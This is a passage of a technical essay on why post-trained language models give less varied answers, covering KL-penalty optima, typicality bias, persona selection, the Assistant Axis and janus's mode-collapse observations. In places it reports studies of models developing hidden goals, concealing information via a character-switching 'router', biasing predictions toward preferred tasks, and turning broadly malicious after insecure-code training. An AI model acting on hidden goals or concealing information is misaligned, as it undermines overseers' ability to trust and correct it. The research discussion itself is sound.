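If the rewards are equal, the split stays at 70–30 whatever β is. A reward gap of 0.1 has little effect when β is 1, but when β is 0.01 it moves almost all the probability to the answer with the higher reward. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that setting, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits.

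In the last column, the optimum is not a sharpened distribution. If "cat" scores higher, it overtakes "dog" once β falls below 0.1 / ln(70/30), or about 0.12. GX-Chen and colleagues derived this crossing point, and in their small simulation the preferred answer switched at about the predicted value. A weak penalty can therefore make a rare answer dominant if raters like it slightly better.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer with some probability in the starting model keeps some probability at the optimum, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but its guarantee is very weak and doesn't contradict the argument above. When "dog" scores 0.1 higher than "cat" and β is 0.01, the model still says "cat" about once in 51,000 answers, so someone who samples 16 answers is unlikely to see it.

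Some researchers have hoped to preserve variety by reversing the penalty, so that it measures the divergence of the starting model from the trained one. Statisticians often describe this direction as covering the whole distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the reversed penalty has a different optimum that can be just as narrow, and that answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions. They conclude that variety depends mainly on β, the rewards and the starting probabilities.

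### When correct answers earn the same reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. Suppose a model gives one correct solution 45% of the time, another correct solution 5% of the time and wrong answers the other 50%. With a small β, the optimum is 90% for the first solution and 10% for the second. Removing the errors reduces overall variety, but the ratio between the correct solutions is still nine to one. At the optimum, these rewards therefore explain the removal of errors but not the narrowing among correct answers that Karouzos and colleagues also found in Olmo 3.

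Actual training can narrow a model further than this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random whole number, either 1 or 2. Both numbers earned the full reward if the format was right. With the ordinary objective, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers in all but one run. In most of those runs the number was 1, which the starting model had been more likely to produce. The few runs that ended on 2 can't have reached the optimum, because with equal rewards 1 remains more likely than 2 at the optimum.

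The path of training offers an explanation. In a simplified model where each answer has its own adjustable score, a training step changes the score in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward minus the average reward. In the example with two correct solutions, the average reward is 0.5, so the common solution's score rises by 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 and the rare one's by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. With a step size of 1, the ratio of their probabilities rises from 9 to about 11, although both solutions earned the same reward. Later steps increase the ratio further until the errors disappear. Chance can add to the imbalance because the model learns only from the answers it samples.

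*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to the goal of maximizing average reward. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different correction, which picks a likely, high-scoring answer as an anchor and raises the reward of every other good answer by β times the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. This cancels the starting model's bias, so all good answers have the same probability at the optimum. With this change, many runs of the test with 1 and 2 gave both numbers about equally often. Changing a few reward values was enough to prevent the narrowing, which supports the view that the objective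 had caused it.

The correction had less effect in ordinary conversation. GX-Chen and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, training on user prompts with a learned reward model. One version raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 4.01 to 4.62, a rise of less than two standard errors, while two ordinary methods lowered it slightly. Mean embedding distance fell from 0.220 before training to between 0.186 and 0.193 with every method, corrected or not. The formula may be right about the optimum but explain only part of the narrowing in open-ended text.

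### Typicality bias

The KL optimum is sharper than the base distribution if likely answers also tend to earn higher rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do, because raters favour familiar text. They cite psychological research in which people liked things better after repeated exposure and judged statements more truthful when they were easier to process. They call the resulting skew in preference data typicality bias.

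Their model of the reward is

R(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

where u is how useful the answer really is, p is its probability in the base model and α is the strength of the bias. A positive α means that, of two equally useful answers, the more typical one scores higher. Putting this reward into the KL optimum gives

q*(y) ∝ p(y)^γ · exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so q* is proportional to p^γ. Since γ is greater than 1, this is sharpening in the strict sense. When γ is 5, the probabilities of three equally good jokes change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 91.9%, 7.1% and 0.9%. Tomihari and Sato derive a special case in which the log-probability is the whole reward and the exponent is 1 + 1/β, which is 21 when β is 0.05.

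The exponent applies to the probability of a whole answer, while a lower temperature acts on one token at a time, so the two have different effects. Suppose half of a model's stories start with "Once" and continue in ten equally likely ways, and half start with "The" and always continue in the same way. A temperature of 0.5 leaves the two openings equally likely. An exponent of 2 on whole stories raises the probability of "The" to 91%, because the one story that starts with "The" was ten times as likely as any story that starts with "Once". Tomihari and Sato prove a general version of this result. The result fits Yang and colleagues' finding that much of the narrowing in chat models happens in the opening words, after which the text becomes easier to predict.

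Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness score and checked whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful, using two large base models to estimate the probabilities. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5, both far enough from zero that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

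The result doesn't establish that raters like familiarity itself. Helpfulness also depends on clarity, relevance and completeness, and a clear answer may be more probable in the base model because the training data contain a lot of clear writing. Matching pairs on correctness doesn't remove these differences, so raters with no preference for familiar text could still produce a positive α. This matters for the claim about human psychology but hardly matters for the KL optimum, since any link between reward and base probability sharpens the distribution.

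The size of the effect is also uncertain. The estimate of α uses log-probabilities averaged per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. In a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of only 0.003 on the total. If the rewards were on the same scale as the ratings, γ would be about 1.06 with a β of 0.05 and 3.9 with a β of 0.001. The test supports the direction of the bias, but how much the bias sharpens a model depends on β and on how developers scale the reward.

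Better reward models would not remove the bias towards conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that this bias is part of human preferences, so a reward model that predicts those preferences perfectly also reproduces it, and collecting more ratings from the same kinds of people doesn't help.

### Asking for several answers at once

If a chat model is a sharpened base model, it may still contain the variety that it rarely shows. Zhang and colleagues tried to bring this variety out with a prompting technique they call Verbalized Sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, they asked for five jokes with a probability for each. They reason that the most likely response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, whereas the most likely response to a request for a set with probabilities is a varied set.

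In creative writing, the technique raised semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed American states with probabilities, the averages over ten trials were close to each state's frequency in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. Direct requests mostly produced California and Texas. RedPajama is only a stand-in for Claude's pretraining data, but the match suggests the model had kept information about the relative frequency of the less common answers.

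Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems at different stages of training with Tulu 3, the open post-training recipe that West and Potts used. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, the score stayed near 30% throughout, and after DPO it was 66.8% of the base model's score.

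These scores count against the claim that typicality bias is the main cause of narrowing. With direct requests, the score fell by 24.6 points at SFT and by another 10 at DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before the model trained on any preferences. Bias in ratings can't directly explain that earlier loss, although people who write or choose demonstrations may also prefer typical text.

The stated probabilities may also contribute little. In a human study by Zhang and colleagues, participants rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

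| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced almost all of the gain. Asking for probabilities made a larger difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent comparison, found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for many answers, and sometimes worse. On questions with many correct answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct ones with an ordinary request and 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

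Chat models asked for a list can produce many answers that they hardly ever give when asked for just one. This counts against the idea that post-training erases the alternatives. It is weaker evidence for sharpening in particular, because a person with a favourite US state can also list the other 49. A model writing a list can also see its earlier answers and avoid them, as West and Potts found with random numbers. Even a model that knows how common each answer is could have some other reason for choosing the same one every time.

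### Narrow demonstrations and balanced answers

SFT has no reward, so reward can't explain any narrowing at that stage. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that SFT has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. Depending on the model and dataset, a model can be more or less varied than the answers it is trained to imitate, and SFT can bring its variety closer to theirs in either case. On this account, any narrowness comes from the demonstrations, as it may have in the Olmo 3 Think line, which had two teacher models.

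SFT on a teacher's answers differs from sharpening because the teacher's most common answers need not be the base model's. If a teacher names most of its characters Elara, SFT will make Elara common even if the base model rarely used the name. The chat model would then have picked up the repetition from the teacher. Explaining it would still not require a new agent choosing the name, but the chat model's distribution would not be a sharper version of the base model's.

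A fall in variety between answers can also hide a rise in variety within each answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 disputed yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. On the disputed questions, the chat model's answers were about 11 times as long, and the average word overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36, where 1 means the same set of words.

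GPT-4 then classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model's answers shifted strongly towards "both" and more consistently received the same classification. If a base model answers a question "yes" three times and "no" twice, while a chat model gives both sides all five times, the entropy of the stances falls from 0.97 bits to zero, but a reader of any one chat answer learns about both positions. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

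They also checked whether the chat model had dropped useful information. For each chat answer, they drew five base model answers and had GPT-4 rate how helpful each one was and how much of its content the chat answer already covered. Base answers with a lot of uncovered content tended to be unhelpful, so much of the lost variety was irrelevant or poor text, as one would expect if training removed errors.

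The evidence comes from models of up to 7 billion parameters at a temperature of 0.5, and it relies on word overlap and GPT-4's judgments. Lake and colleagues found no sign that training had suppressed particular viewpoints in their two datasets, but they caution against assuming the same elsewhere. Merging views also can't explain narrowing when a model must name one number or choose one of two tasks, because it can't give a balanced answer in those cases. And a habit of presenting both sides could itself be a character trait, so it doesn't rule out a single persona.

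A second experiment by Lake and colleagues tested whether chat-style answers already exist in the base model's distribution. They gave the base model examples of the chat model's answers and a short summary of the answer to imitate. On the open-ended questions, the best of five attempts had a word overlap of 0.33 with a real chat answer, almost the same as the average overlap between two chat answers (0.34). On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Using the best of five attempts favors the base model, and the summary supplied much of the content. Still, the base model could produce an answer close to a typical chat answer without further training. This fits the idea that post-training mostly reweights existing answers, but under persona selection we would also expect a base model to be able to imitate the Assistant when prompted.

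### Why the formula fits every explanation

The KL optimum can look like a complete explanation of a chat model's behaviour, in which training has rewards, a starting distribution and a penalty, and the narrow answers follow. But the same formula can produce any distribution at all over the same answers. For a trained model q and a starting model p that give some probability to the same answers, set

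R(y) = β log(q(y) / p(y)) + c

where c is any constant. Dividing by β and taking the exponential gives q(y)/p(y) times a constant. Multiplying by p(y) leaves q(y) times that constant, which disappears in the rescaling. The optimum for this reward is therefore q itself, however q came about.

DPO relies on this fact. In the loss that Lanchantin and colleagues give, β times the log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities replaces a separate reward. The same calculation works for a model trained only with SFT, without a reward model, and would even work for a model programmed to name a particular pet.

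Suppose the chat model that picks the same one of two tasks nine times in ten began as a model that was evenly split. With a β of 0.05, a reward gap of 0.05 × ln 9, or about 0.11, accounts for the change exactly. That gap could have come from raters' preference for familiar text, their liking for a character whom the task suits, or training that rewarded the results of the choice, and the probabilities for this prompt would be the same in each case.

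The formula also has a separate set of rewards for each prompt and does not require them to be consistent with one another. A preference for familiar wording, a persona and a goal would each link the rewards across prompts in a different way, so only behaviour across many prompts can distinguish between these three explanations.

Strict sharpening, unlike reweighting in general, can be tested with a single prompt. Among equally good answers, the one most likely under the chat model should also have been the most likely under the base model. If it was rare in the base model, something other than sharpening made it the most likely, although reweighting with a suitable reward would still reproduce the result.

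## The view that post-training selects one character

A base model can write as a surgeon, a pirate or an anonymous forum user, and its answer to a question depends on which character it is writing as. If post-training selects one character, the chat model's answers vary less because the others no longer contribute. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, sets out this view and calls the selected character the Assistant. Unlike sharpening, which acts on the answers to each prompt separately, persona selection links the answers to different prompts, because the same character gives all of them.

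Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers who described language models as simulators of the people whose text they predict.

### Language models as simulators

In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, janus argued that OpenAI's GPT models did not fit the categories AI safety researchers had used until then. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *janus simulators* summarizes the argument that GPT is not an agent with goals, a genie that carries out commands or an oracle that answers questions. janus compared GPT to the laws of physics, which govern both people and rocks but don't share people's goals. Likewise, a language model can generate a character who wants something without wanting anything itself.

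*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a small neural network trained on 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia. The encyclopedia has three types of author in equal numbers. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author, and the network was not given the authors' identities. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% a type B author and 36% only a type O author. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article.

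Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, and the network wrote type A statements 89% of the time. This is a small example of persona selection. The network learned no new statements, but its articles became less varied because it now wrote mostly as one type of author. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent, since its beliefs change from one article to the next. Inferring a real author is much harder than telling three fixed types apart, and Andreas acknowledges that real language models do it less cleanly.

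In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) similarly think that a model maintains a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far, and that each new line narrows it. They compare this to a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object but has not committed to one. If the player gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name different objects, each consistent with its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues also hold that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or agency of its own. Their paper is about base models, but Marks and colleagues extend the picture to post-trained models.

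### Training answers as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues describe post-training as an update of the model's distribution over characters. If a training example answers prompt x with y, characters who would probably give that answer gain weight and the others lose it. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of a character z is

P(z | x, y) ∝ P(z) · P(y | x, z)

Suppose a base model writes as two equally likely characters, Ann and Ben. When asked to choose between tea and coffee, Ann says "tea" 90% of the time and Ben 30%. When asked to choose between cats and dogs, Ann says "cats" 80% of the time and Ben 10%. The base model says "tea" 60% of the time and "cats" 45% of the time. A training example with the answer "tea" is three times as likely to come from Ann, so training on it raises Ann's probability from 50% to 75%. This raises the probability of "cats" to 62.5%, although the example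 didn't mention animals.

Experiments on real models have found this kind of carry-over. Marks and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then expressed a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States had 38 states, as if it were still the 19th century. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious, since code written on request is not evidence of a malicious author.

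Wang and colleagues found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls this broad misbehaviour and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues caution that features learned before post-training may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would find them more often than new ones. All of this supports the claim that training changes a model's apparent character. It is weaker evidence about variety in outputs, since a malicious character's outputs can be as varied as a helpful one's.

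The persona selection model is a more modest view than its name suggests. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, describes post-training as refining the Assistant roughly within the space of existing personas. Marks and colleagues allow that the Assistant can learn new skills, such as the syntax for using software tools. They don't claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona in every context. They think post-training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, which the conversation narrows further, so some variety between characters could survive.

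### Reinforcement learning as a Bayesian update

The optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model's distribution p(y) as the prior, exp(R(y)/β) as the evidence and the optimum q* as the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts this reading and notes that a strong penalty keeps the update small. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the result was already known in research on control as inference, which treats decision-making as a probability problem.

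Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian description explains why RLHF works, because they attribute its success to approximating a distribution rather than maximizing reward. Their evidence is that reward maximization fails without the penalty because outputs lose their variety, while methods that move a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well.

It is tempting to read this as a proof of persona selection, but the formula says nothing about characters. To bring them in, write the starting model as a mixture in which character z has weight w(z) and gives answer y with probability p(y | z). The optimum is then also a mixture, with new weights

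w*(z) ∝ w(z) · Σ p(y | z) exp(R(y)/β)

where the sum runs over the answers y. Each character's own answers also shift towards higher rewards. If "tea" scores 0.1 higher than "coffee" and β is 0.05, Ann's weight rises from 50% to 70%. Her probability of saying "tea" rises from 90% to 98.5%, and Ben's from 30% to 76%. Training has partly selected Ann and partly changed what both characters say.

Now suppose "cats" and "dogs" earn equal rewards. The optimum for that question is still 45% "cats", because the formula applies to each prompt separately. Under persona selection, Ann's larger weight would carry over and raise "cats" to 59%. Whether the weight carries over depends on how a neural network generalizes from one prompt to another, which the formula doesn't describe. Korbak and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with persona selection but doesn't imply it.

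Actual training also departs from the ideal update. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain a regular relation other researchers found between the reward and how far a model has moved during RLHF. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that RLHF models predicted ordinary text worse than the base models they came from, which is a further problem for the idea that a chat model is only a conditioned base model. Conditioning could explain part of this, because a model conditioned on the Assistant would give other writers' text a low probability until the context showed who was writing. But the RLHF models still predicted text worse after further training on text prediction, which suggests that post-training had changed more than how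 probable each character was.

### Variety within and between characters

A base model's answers vary for two reasons. Each character may answer in different ways, and different characters may answer differently from one another. Information theory separates the two exactly:

H(Y) = Σ w(z) H(Y | z) + I(Y; Z)

H(Y) is the total entropy of the answers, and the sum is the average entropy within each character. The mutual information, I(Y; Z), measures how much one can learn from an answer about which character gave it. For the question about tea, the total entropy is 0.971 bits, the average entropy within each character is 0.675 bits, and the mutual information is the remaining 0.296 bits.

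When post-training selects a single character, the between-character part of the entropy falls to zero, because an answer can't reveal which character is speaking if there is only one. The within-character part, previously an average over the characters, becomes the entropy of that character's answers, which is 0.469 bits for Ann and 0.881 bits for Ben.

Sharpening can reduce either part of the entropy. If it makes each character's answers more predictable, the entropy within characters falls while all the characters remain. If it sharpens the weights of the characters themselves, it comes close to selecting one. For example, raising a 70–30 split between two characters to the third power and renormalizing gives 93–7.

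A single question therefore can't show which process has narrowed a model's answers. If a chat model says "tea" 90% of the time, post-training may have selected Ann, or it may have sharpened the base model's answers with a power of about 5.4. The two explanations differ on the question about cats and dogs:

| | "Tea" | "Cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 45% |
| Ann selected | 90% | 80% |
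| Answers sharpened, power 5.4 | 90% | 25% |

Sharpening and selecting Ann produce the same answers about tea, but they move the answers about cats in opposite directions. Sharpening makes the base model's more common answer, "dogs", even more common. Ann prefers cats, so selecting her makes "cats" the more common answer.

Each question in this test needs its own conversation, because in a shared one the base model tends to give answers that fit one character. Its most likely pair is then "tea" with "cats", at 37.5%. Sharpening the probabilities of whole pairs with the same power raises "cats" to about 66%, which looks much more like selection. The characters' answers also have to be known in advance. A real base model can write so many characters that one will fit almost any two answers, so a researcher who chooses the character afterwards can explain almost any result.

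### A selected character may itself be varied

Selecting one character can make answers more varied. Suppose one character always says "tea" and another says it half the time. If the two are equally likely, the base model outputs "tea" 75% of the time, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. Selecting the second character raises the entropy to 1 bit. For persona selection to explain narrowing, the Assistant must also be a character whose answers vary little.

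Definitions of a persona don't require uniform output. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. The speaker must have consistent values but can write formally at work and casually with friends. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, accept that post-training selects a stable, prosocial Assistant, but object that a good adviser comforts a person in crisis and challenges one in denial. In both cases the behaviour varies with the situation. A character's behaviour could also vary when the situation stays the same, as when a novelist invents a different plot every time.

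Training could even widen the range of characters. *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a forum post, points out that human raters contradict one another and themselves, so their ratings give conflicting evidence about what the Assistant is like. A model trained on them might behave as noticeably different characters on different prompts. The post offers no measurements, but its argument follows from treating ratings as evidence about the Assistant's character.

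Some of the measured loss of diversity is hard to attribute to a character's values. A helpful assistant has no obvious reason to keep naming invented people Astrid, as the Llama model did in tests by Lanchantin and colleagues. Persona selection better explains repeated answers that express a value or a taste, such as a model's choice between two tasks.

### The Assistant Axis

If post-training selects a character, its position among other characters might be visible in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this position in three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They wrote five versions of instructions for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under each version, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged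 how well each answer expressed the role, and the researchers discarded answers that didn't express it. For each role, they averaged the activations from answers that played the role fully into one vector, and those from answers in which the model still identified itself as an AI into another. A role could therefore have two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The strongest direction was similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Characters such as bards and ghosts lay towards one end, and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The models' ordinary answers, given without a role, lay almost at the consultants' end, 3% of the full range from the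 edge. On the other leading directions, the ordinary answers lay 27% to 50% of the range from the nearer edge. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the average activation of ordinary answers and the average across roles that the model played fully.

This direction may have stood out partly because the analysis included vectors for both fully and partly played roles, so some of the variation was bound to concern closeness to the Assistant. But a similar direction appeared when Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 personality traits instead of roles, and changing the activations along the axis changed behaviour. For example, Qwen normally gave its real name even when told to act as a debugger, but when its activations were shifted away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience.

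Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training had created the axis by adding it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The models completed openings such as "My job is to", with 400 completions at each strength. With a stronger push towards the Assistant, they described more supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings. This is good evidence that the chat models inherited at least part of the Assistant from helpful human characters in the pretraining text.

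Chat models drifted from the Assistant persona in some conversations. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations per topic, each up to 15 turns long. The chat models stayed near their usual position in the persona space when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position. Messages that pressed a model to reflect on its own processes or describe its experiences moved it furthest. Researchers who study AI preferences and welfare ask many questions of this kind, so their interviews may draw answers from a different part of the persona space than a coding session would.

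The study locates the Assistant but doesn't measure narrowing. The default position is an average over many answers, which doesn't show how widely those answers vary. A direct test would compare the spread of repeated answers along these directions in a base model and its chat version. The three models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none wrote out its reasoning before answering.

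### Where the agency lies

Even if a chat model usually speaks as the Assistant, the Assistant may not be the only source of its goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on where agency lies in a chat model. They define agency as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred outcome.

On the operating system view, the language model runs the Assistant much as a computer runs a program, and any goals belong to the Assistant. An answer that the model keeps repeating could then express the Assistant's preference, but not the underlying model's. The shoggoth view, named after a fictional alien creature, is at the other extreme. It holds that the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them, so even a complete understanding of the Assistant would not predict everything the model does.

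The router view, which lies between these, is that post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which character answers. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as a character whose knowledge ends in 2025 or as one whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as a liar, or it could switch to the less informed character whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the model conceals information although neither character lies. A router could also produce narrow answers to each prompt while using different characters for different prompts, so low variety per prompt would not show that the model has a single persona.

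Marks and colleagues report mixed evidence. Outside the chat format, chat models usually write much like base models, which counts against strong hidden goals. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a coin flip in the user's text, it favoured the outcome that led to a task it preferred. A purely predictive model should have no such bias, although the Assistant's traits could have affected the rest of the model's writing. Marks and colleagues don't consider these observations conclusive.

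Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most of a model's agency to lie in its personas. Post-training may teach a model little that is fundamentally new, and reusing a character the model can already write is an easy way to fit the training data. Neither reason is conclusive, because neural networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on. Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it is a complete explanation or that it will hold as post-training grows. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critical forum post, calls the theory incomplete even for today's models. Marks and colleagues did not find that the theory became a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they present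 this as an impression, not a measurement.

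## The view that narrowing reveals a chooser

Post-training might turn a base model into a chooser, a system that picks options because of how it ranks their outcomes, rather than only sharpening its answers or selecting one of its characters. A chooser with a favourite outcome would keep giving whichever answer led to it, so its answers would vary little.

An early version of this idea appears in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which janus wrote while working at Conjecture and published in November 2022. Most of its evidence comes from text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model in OpenAI's GPT-3 series, which janus compared with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model.

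### The behaviour of text-davinci-002

When janus asked "are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%, while the base model's answers varied widely. "Are AIs real?" and similar questions produced almost the same template. janus first suspected that the model had learned a tactful reply to controversial questions and was applying it too broadly.

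That explanation looked insufficient when janus had the model write greentexts, short anecdotes in the style of the forum 4chan, about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA. The narrator almost always left soon after the story began, even when janus restarted the text from a slightly later point. OpenAI's training examples probably included few such stories, so janus inferred that the narrowing had spread beyond those examples.

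Random numbers gave a similar result. Asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 by far the highest probability. The top number usually stayed the same after small changes to the prompt, but entirely different prompts often changed it, usually to 33 or 42, and the top number's probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. When the prompt described a fair die, the model gave the highest number the most probability.

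text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's, except that 42 was often the top number for both. This is a problem for strict sharpening, which preserves the base model's ranking. davinci was probably the wrong base model for the comparison, as janus acknowledged in a footnote. code-davinci-002 was more likely the right one, but its number predictions were typically close to davinci's and also appeared unrelated to text-davinci-002's.

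Raising the temperature did not bring the variety back. At 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9 they quickly turned into nonsense, but stayed close to the template until the first nonsense word. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the template's next token has a probability of 99%, one sensible alternative has 0.5%, and 1,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.5%:

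| Temperature | Template token | Sensible alternative | All nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.4 | 84.2% | 1.9% | 13.9% |
| 1.9 | 37.1% | 2.3% | 60.6% |

The sensible alternative gains less than two percentage points, while nonsense comes to dominate the output. If training had raised every token probability in the base model to the same power, the matching temperature would have restored the original distribution exactly. It didn't, so training did something other than just lower the temperature. Training may still have sharpened the distribution over whole answers, which a higher token temperature can't reverse either.

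Finally, janus edited the model's answers halfway through and let it continue at temperature 0. One edit inserted the remark that some people believe in bugs because they naively mistake shadows for substance. The model worked the remark into its answer and then ended with the same sentence as before, word for word. Most small edits had a similar result, although one produced the answer that bugs are probably real. janus called these recurring endings attractors and found none like them in the base model, even at low temperatures.

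### From a fixed answer to a goal

janus described a prompt to a base model as a window onto many possible worlds, with each sample showing a different one. text-davinci-002 instead gave almost no probability to most continuations that made sense, even accurate and harmless ones. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus wrote that this behaviour resembles that of a "coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator", but added that the significance of the resemblance was not yet clear. A later forum post, *compendium of problems with rlhf*, is less cautious and states that reinforcement learning makes a system more goal-directed.

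The resemblance becomes an argument once the steps are filled in:

1. Training on text prediction rewards a model for spreading its probability as widely as the data do.
2. Training on outcomes rewards a high average score.
3. If one answer scores highest, a model that maximizes the score perfectly will always give that answer.
4. text-davinci-002 often behaves almost like this, and its text returns to the same ending after an edit.
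5. It has therefore probably learned to aim for that ending.

Steps 2 and 3 are correct when training has no KL penalty, and approximately correct when the penalty is weak. But they show that successful optimization leads to a fixed answer. Step 5 requires the converse, that a fixed answer comes from successful optimization, and a fixed answer may have other causes.

The argument is stronger if it rests on how the text reaches its ending. A commenter on later work drew a comparison with a chess grandmaster playing a mediocre opponent, who may have many equally good moves that all lead to a win. By this comparison, the evidence for a goal is that the ending varies much less than the route, especially after something disturbs the route. The edits to the answers about bugs were a small test of this, because the text continued from the inserted remark and still reached its usual ending.

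The wedding-party stories fit this pattern better than anything text-davinci-002 wrote. janus heard about them from Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. Most of the stories reached the wedding through a sensible transition. In at least one, the model wrote a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding, which is the closest example in the post of a system changing its method to reach the same end. janus suggested that this might be power-seeking in a technical sense, meaning moving towards situations that allow more outcomes, because a section break frees the text from what came before.

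OpenAI's overtrained summarizer fits this view less well. Researchers trained it too hard against a model of human ratings, and it wrote its summaries to one template, with misspellings such as "postponees". Reward training narrowed its output, but the misspellings suggest that it had absorbed quirks of the reward model, and they are hard to explain as part of a plan to write summaries that people would like.

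### The correction about RLHF

janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used it to train text-davinci-002. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, an article by a company that supplies training data, describes the method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs. OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003.

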